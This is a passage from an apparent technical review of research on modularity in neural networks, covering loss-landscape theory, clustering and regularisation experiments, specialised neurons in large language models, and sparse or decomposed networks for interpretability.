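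Wentworth also offered a calculation. The width of a peak in performance f depends on the determinant of the matrix of its second derivatives, which for two parameters is

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta_1^2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta_2^2} - \left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}\right)^2$$

The last term measures how strongly the parameters interact. As Wentworth pointed out, interaction makes the determinant smaller. A smaller determinant means a broader peak, so the formula supports the conclusion that stronger interactions make peaks broader. Wentworth concluded the opposite, that peaks are broadest when interactions are weak.

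If a network's error near its minimum is x² + y², where x and y are parameters, the determinant of its Hessian is 4. Adding an interaction, to make x² + xy + y², lowers the determinant to 3 and makes the region of low error about 15% larger, because a change in one parameter can now partly cancel a change in the other. The same holds for interactions between modules, as long as the curvature within each module stays the same. Modular solutions could still have broader regions of low error, but they would need some other advantage.

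In 2022 Bushnaq's team reported that its first experiments on the retina task seemed to support the link between modularity and broadness. The team gave no figures and asked others to repeat the work.

A more careful version of the argument came from Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They measure broadness with the learning coefficient λ, a quantity from singular learning theory, which is a mathematical theory of how models with redundant parameters learn. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a solution where the error is within ε of its minimum. For small ε,

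$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from possible logarithmic factors. In the simplest case, some parameters have no effect on the error, and each of the others raises it in proportion to the square of the change. Then λ is half the number of parameters that matter. A network with ten parameters that all matter has λ = 5. If four of them are free to vary, λ = 3. Requiring the error to be 100 times closer to its minimum shrinks the region by a factor of 10¹⁰ in the first network but only 10⁶ in the second.

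The argument for modularity depends on whether these freedoms interfere with one another. If the error is w₁² and the network has two more parameters, w₂ and w₃, both can vary together without changing the error. If the error is w₁²w₂², either w₁ or w₂ can move away from zero on its own, but moving both raises the error. The solutions form a cross instead of filling the plane, so the two apparent freedoms count as only one.

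If a network consists of two unconnected modules, a harmless change inside one can't affect whether a change inside the other is harmless, so their degrees of freedom add. If the second module uses some of the first module's internal values, only changes to the first that don't alter those values are guaranteed not to interfere with the second. The more values the modules share, the fewer such changes are likely to exist. This gives a reason why separation should help, which Wentworth's informal argument lacked.

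Bushnaq and colleagues call the argument heuristic, and it has several gaps. Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner that updates probabilities over all parameter settings by Bayes' rule, so applying it to SGD requires assuming that SGD behaves similarly. Its predictions apply directly only to solutions with the lowest possible error, which real networks rarely reach. Modular solutions with low error might also not exist for a given task, or non-modular ones might vastly outnumber them.

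The largest gap is that the calculation holds the weights between modules fixed, at zero if the modules are completely separate, and does not establish how much freedom those weights would add or remove. This could matter a great deal, because if ten equal modules share a layer in which every neuron can connect to every neuron in the next, nine tenths of the weights run between modules. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore do not claim that more modular networks reliably have lower learning coefficients overall, although they know of no compensating advantage for less modular ones.

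The same reasoning leads to a new way of finding modules. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate how much a set of connections interferes by dividing each connection's strength by the smallest strength that matters, then adding the logarithms of the results. If that smallest strength is 0.001, two connections of strength 0.01 interfere as much as one of strength 0.1. The best division into modules would then have the lowest total for connections between modules. The estimate assumes that each connection removes freedom independently and that connections of equal strength remove equal amounts, so they offer it only as a rough starting point.

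*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) also builds on research into these freedoms, but looks for parameters that don't affect the network's output on particular inputs, rather than on the whole dataset. Its method splits a network's parameters into simple components and tries to use as few as possible for each input.

### What a capable agent has to remember

One recent result does have a full proof and uses the word "modularity". *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes up Wentworth's programme for agents that see only part of their surroundings and must rely on memory. The agent's memory is some function of its past observations and actions. In a test, the agent bets on whether a certain event will follow a given series of actions. Its regret, δ, is the fraction by which its average chance of winning falls short of the best possible.

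Now suppose the tests come in separate blocks, such as questions about weather and questions about food. Let pᵢ be the share of tests in block i. Nayebi's Corollary 3 limits how often the agent's memory can merge two histories, meaning that it ends up in the same state after both, when a test from that block requires opposite confident bets. If qᵢ is the probability of this for a random pair of histories and a random test from the block, then

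$$q_i \le \frac{2\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

Here γ is the margin of confidence. The event must have a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other.

In the proof, an agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way after both. If the right bets are opposite, its chances of betting wrongly in the two cases add up to 1, so it is wrong half the time on average. A wrong bet adds at least c(γ) to regret, so each merger adds at least c(γ)/2 on average. An agent with low overall regret can't make many such mergers in any block, unless the block is a very small share of the tests.

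For example, let γ = 0.25, so that the event has a probability of at least 75% after one history and at most 25% after the other. Then c(γ) = 2/3. If half of the tests belong to the block and the agent's regret is 1%, the bound is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 2/3} = 0.06$$

The agent's memory can merge histories that need opposite bets in at most 6% of cases.

Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but it requires only that the memory keep certain information, not that it keep the information for different blocks in different places. A memory that stores the agent's entire history merges nothing, so it satisfies the bound for every block, however its contents are organized. The proof also makes little use of the division into blocks. The blocks could all depend on the same information, and dividing by pᵢ only makes the bound for each block looser than the bound for all the tests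 together, 3% in this example.

Suppose one block requires the agent to remember whether it is raining, and the other requires it to remember whether there is food nearby. A modular memory would keep each fact in its own cell. A tangled memory could use the first cell to record whether the two answers are the same and the second to record whether there is food. The agent would then have to read both cells to find out whether it is raining. Both memories distinguish all four combinations of rain and food, so the corollary allows both.

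Nayebi's discussion nevertheless lists "modular specialization" among the features that competent agents should develop. Another result in the paper, about memories that keep only the distinctions they need, doesn't establish this either. It determines the memory's contents only up to a reversible relabelling, and such a relabelling turns the modular memory in this example into the tangled one. A theorem that distinguished between them would need to assume some further pressure, such as a penalty for each cell the agent has to read.

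## Evidence from trained neural networks, and what it means for interpretability

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for each connection between neurons. If SGD still produces modules, the cause must be less direct, such as broad minima or the variety of tasks in the training data. Researchers have found modules in some trained networks but not in others, and sometimes the result depended on how they measured modularity.

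### Clusters in the weights

Much of the early evidence comes from Daniel Filan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) brings this work together. The group treated neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as connection strengths, then used a standard algorithm to divide each network into clusters. They measured modularity with the n-cut rather than Q. The n-cut adds up the share of each cluster's total connection strength that leads out of the cluster, so a low n-cut means the network divides easily.

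A network with many weights near zero may divide easily however those weights are arranged. The group therefore compared each network with copies whose weights it had shuffled within each layer. Fully connected image classifiers trained without an L1 or L2 penalty reliably divided more easily than 98% of their shuffled copies. An L1 penalty, based on the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to zero, while an L2 penalty, based on the sum of their squares, mostly shrinks them. Both had irregular effects on clustering. Several well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also divided more easily than their shuffled copies.

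When Filan gave networks two different images at once and asked for the sum of their classes, the networks were somewhat easier to divide into modules than networks given two images of the same class.

In 2022, however, Bushnaq's team cited Filan as saying that a repeat of the clustering experiments with a different measure had found no more modularity than expected by chance. In its own work, the team also found that a measure based on weights and one based on derivatives could give opposite results on whether a network was modular.

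The n-cut can be misleading because it depends on a network's weights, and different weights can produce the same behaviour. If a neuron passes on positive totals and outputs zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output, but it can change the n-cut. Filan had to correct for this when training networks with a penalty that encouraged clustering. Without pruning, which removes weak connections, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93. But shuffled copies of the penalised networks averaged 8.14, so the penalty had mainly changed the sizes of the weights rather than arranging them into clusters. With pruning, the penalised networks had a lower n-cut than their shuffled copies (5.51 versus 6.31), but their test accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 93.4% for pruned networks trained without the penalty.

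Clusters are useful for interpretability only if they do distinct jobs. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a test of this, also reported by Filan, that removes one cluster's neurons from one layer and compares the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size. The clusters were unusually likely to be important, but in some networks they were no more important on average than random groups. Neurons in the same cluster also tended to respond to similar image features, though not to the same image classes.

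### Noise and penalties on activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to apply a different curved function to each of four numbers, a task that divides perfectly into four independent parts. Ordinary training produced networks that solved the task but mixed the four inputs, then undid the mixing in later layers.

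Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the neurons' activity during training. Noise of constant size made no difference, but noise that grew with a neuron's activity led to four separate tracks. For a network with one hidden layer, the average extra error from noise is

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_j |h_j|^{\alpha} \sum_i W_{ij}^2$$

Here h_j is the activity of hidden neuron j, W_ij is the weight from that neuron to output i, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The variance of the noise is constant if α = 0, proportional to activity if α = 1, roughly as in real nerve cells, and proportional to the square of activity if α = 2.

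For example, suppose a network only has to copy two numbers, x and y. A modular hidden layer contains x and y themselves. A tangled one contains (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, from which the output weights can recover both numbers. In both layers, the squared outgoing weights of each hidden neuron add up to 1, so constant noise of variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected squared error, and training with it does not favor the modular layer. This added error has the same formula as an L2 penalty, which also failed to produce modules in Qian and colleagues' experiments.

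With α = 1, the cost is σ² times the sum of the absolute activities. If x = 1 and y = 0, that sum is 1 for the modular layer and about 1.41 for the tangled one. But if x and y are both 1, the sum is 2 for the modular layer and still about 1.41 for the tangled one. Accordingly, Qian and colleagues found that this noise made a network without curved activation functions modular when only one input was active at a time. All four inputs were active in their main task, where the modules seem to have depended on activation functions that treat positive and negative totals differently.

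Dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, is a form of noise with α = 2, and it also produced modules. This may help explain why Filan found that VGG image networks were reliably more modular than their shuffled copies only if training included dropout and pruning. Some ordinary training methods may therefore favour modules by accident.

The networks also became modular without noise, when Qian and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that multiplies each neuron's squared activity by its squared outgoing weights. If the task required mixing two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate tracks after that. If the task required mixing at the end, the network mixed only in its last layer.

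Both methods have drawbacks. Stronger noise produced clearer modules but larger errors. The amount of data needed for the penalty grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs, because the network has to learn from examples that each output depends on only one input. In Qian and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples is roughly proportional to Dmᴰ, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed for one. If m = 5, going from four inputs to eight multiplies the examples needed by 1,250.

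These experiments looked for modules in the wiring between neurons. The tangled layer in the copying example would fail that test, but it is a rotation of the modular layer, so x and y still occupy separate directions. When Qian and colleagues used tanh activations, even the penalty produced weaker modules. Saha and colleagues, also using tanh, found tasks that shared neurons but occupied separate subspaces. Some of the networks that Qian and colleagues classed as non-modular might also keep tasks in separate subspaces.

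### Penalties on weights

Clune and colleagues found that connection costs produce modules in simulated evolution. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) tested a similar pressure in networks trained by gradient descent. Each network received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and had to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a separate block of outputs for each calculation.

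To find the weights that mattered for a rule, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much that rule's outputs changed. They then kept the quarter of each layer's weights with the largest effects, except any whose effect was practically zero, and set the rest to zero. The reduced network usually kept much of its accuracy on the chosen rule and did worse on the others.

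They also scored how concentrated the selected weights' influence was on single rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty and 0.28 with no penalty. An L2 penalty gave lower scores than L1 in the deeper layers and left many more weights in use. The first hidden layer remained largely shared between rules even under strong L1 penalties.

The extracted parts could also work in new combinations. Shi and colleagues calculated a(a + b) without further training by passing a and the output of the addition part to the multiplication part. Under strong L1 penalties, this worked at least as well as the full network did on that rule. Recombination was also possible without a penalty, but the parts were much larger.

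The deepest layer's high score may partly result from the network's design. If an L1 penalty removes enough output weights that a neuron feeds only one rule's outputs, every weight into that neuron automatically becomes specialised. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified the rules and their separate outputs in advance, and that testing weights one at a time can miss backup routes.

By contrast, Qian and colleagues found that an L1 penalty removed many connections from a shallow network that had to copy its inputs, but did not produce modules. The two findings are compatible, since a weight can serve a single rule without belonging to an isolated group of neurons. The positions of connections may matter as well as their number. *Growing Brains* (2023) gave neurons positions in space and penalised long connections in networks trained on several cognitive tasks. This balanced accuracy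 and sparseness better than a plain L1 penalty did.

### Several tasks and changing tasks

Networks that learn several tasks seem to become more modular even without a special penalty. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* compared recurrent networks trained on one cognitive task, on several at once, and on several introduced one after another. Training on several tasks increased modularity, especially when there were more tasks than the network could easily represent. Introducing the tasks one after another increased it most.

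*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) also found that specialisation depends on scarcity. In networks that already had modules, the modules took on different jobs only if the environment had features that could be separated, and mainly if the network had few resources.

A reader of the 2022 work by Bushnaq's team tried a small version of its proposed test. The network saw two handwritten digits, x and y, and had to output ax + by. The reader chose new whole numbers between −8 and 8 for a and b every ten passes through the data, finishing with a = b = 1. Other networks learned x + y throughout. The reader then replaced one digit in the image and measured how far the network's activations moved, relative to their overall size. Smaller changes should mean more modularity, because in a modular network the part that handles the other digit shouldn't change.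 The change averaged about 0.55 with varying goals and 0.68 with a fixed one, over roughly four runs each.

The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the measure is weak. Rotating all the activations changes neither their size nor the distance they move, so the measure can't distinguish the modular layer in the copying example from the tangled one. A network whose activations hardly responded to either digit would also get a low value. The reader was also dissatisfied with the measure. Training with varying goals sometimes failed altogether.

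### Separate neurons in large language models

Language models, which learn many kinds of task at once, provide the best current evidence that ordinary training can produce specialised parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron counted as important to a task if its activity differed between the two questions and the model's answer was sensitive to that difference.

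For each task, the study took the top 0.1% of neurons. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Replacing the activity of one task's top neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9%, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%. The separation was clearest for language:

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Loss of accuracy within the domain | Loss in other domains |
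|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The neurons seem to respond to more than the difference in vocabulary between social questions, which mention people, and physical ones, which mention objects. GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, represents such words but can't do the reasoning tasks, and it separated only language from everything else.

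The method probably underestimates how much the domains share. A neuron that is equally active for both versions of a question scores zero, even if the model couldn't answer either version without it. The results therefore show that the neurons that determine which answer the model gives are largely separate, but all four domains could share much of the remaining machinery.

The study argues that specialisation doesn't require the energy costs that brains face, because nothing in these models' training objective penalises active neurons. It suggests that the cause is interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require several kinds of reasoning at once, and if they all used the same neurons, improving one would disturb the others. This resembles Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's explanation, in which a network becomes modular because it has to do several things. The interference explanation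 is also compatible with the findings on scarcity, because even a very large model may have too little capacity for the amount of text it has to predict.

### From modules to human concepts

Wentworth draws a hopeful conclusion for interpretability from the work on varying goals. If systems develop modules that reflect the parts of their environment, and humans think in terms of the same parts, then trained networks should have an internal structure that people can understand, at least if they know the environment.

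This requires that modules exist, that they match human concepts, and that researchers can find them. For example, a network could have separate parts that don't match any concept we have a word for, or the part for a familiar concept could be spread across thousands of neurons.

The language model study offers some evidence that the model's internal divisions match human concepts. Grouping the tasks purely by which neurons they shared produced groups that agreed well with the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, the researchers had chosen the tasks to represent those domains, so the experiment could not have revealed a way of dividing up thought that nobody had considered.

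Concepts can also be separable without having their own neurons. Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models, even though the same neurons contributed to both. Here too, the researchers supplied the concepts. To find the language subspaces, they used pairs of sentences with the same meaning or the same grammatical pattern, then checked whether sentences with the same meaning were close together in one subspace and sentences with the same grammar in the other. This shows that the information is separable, but it is weaker evidence for separate computations than their experiments on recurrent networks, where they removed a subspace and measured the damage.

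For AI safety, the most useful module would be one that contained a system's goals. In 2022 Bushnaq's team imagined training an agent to move around a small two-dimensional world while its objective kept changing. The agent would need the same navigation skills each time, so it might develop a separate module for the objective. Researchers could then look for the parameters that encode a safe, limited system's goals, freeze them, and let the rest of the system become more capable. The team wrote that it "highly doubt[ed]" this would work and described the plan as only a story to show why such research matters.

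Finding a goal module might not be enough to understand it. Filan trained networks only to predict the reward in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin, so each network was in effect a goal module that had already been isolated. The networks made accurate predictions on ordinary test data, but they did not represent the relevant features well and made large errors on unfamiliar images. One network predicted a reward of 9.8 for an edited game image. After 128 small changes designed to raise the prediction, the image was mostly random-looking pixels and the predicted reward was 1,217. Standard interpretability tools exposed these failures but did not clearly show what the networks were computing.

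### Making networks easier to take apart

Researchers can train networks to have readable parts, rather than hope that ordinary training produces them. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forces most of the weights in a language model to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance on the task, and called what remained a circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that were about equally good at predicting text. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

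*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

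Forcing most weights to zero reduces a model's ability to predict text. Understanding a sparse model also doesn't directly explain the dense models that people use. To address this second problem, the OpenAI researchers train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. The two models have to work even when some layers come from one and some from the other. This ties the sparse model to the dense one, but it requires a new training run.

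Parameter decomposition, the approach of *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, leaves the original network as it is. A small matrix shows how splitting the weights can help:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the input is (1, 1), the first component produces the whole output, (3, 3), and the second produces nothing. If the input is (1, −1), only the second component contributes. A network that receives only these two inputs therefore has two separate mechanisms. The matrix on the left looks tangled because each of its four weights belongs to both.

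The result depends on the choice of data. The input (1, 0) activates both components, and if such inputs were common, this division would be less natural. In a large network, researchers don't know the components in advance, so they have to search for them with a further round of optimisation and then work out what each one does.
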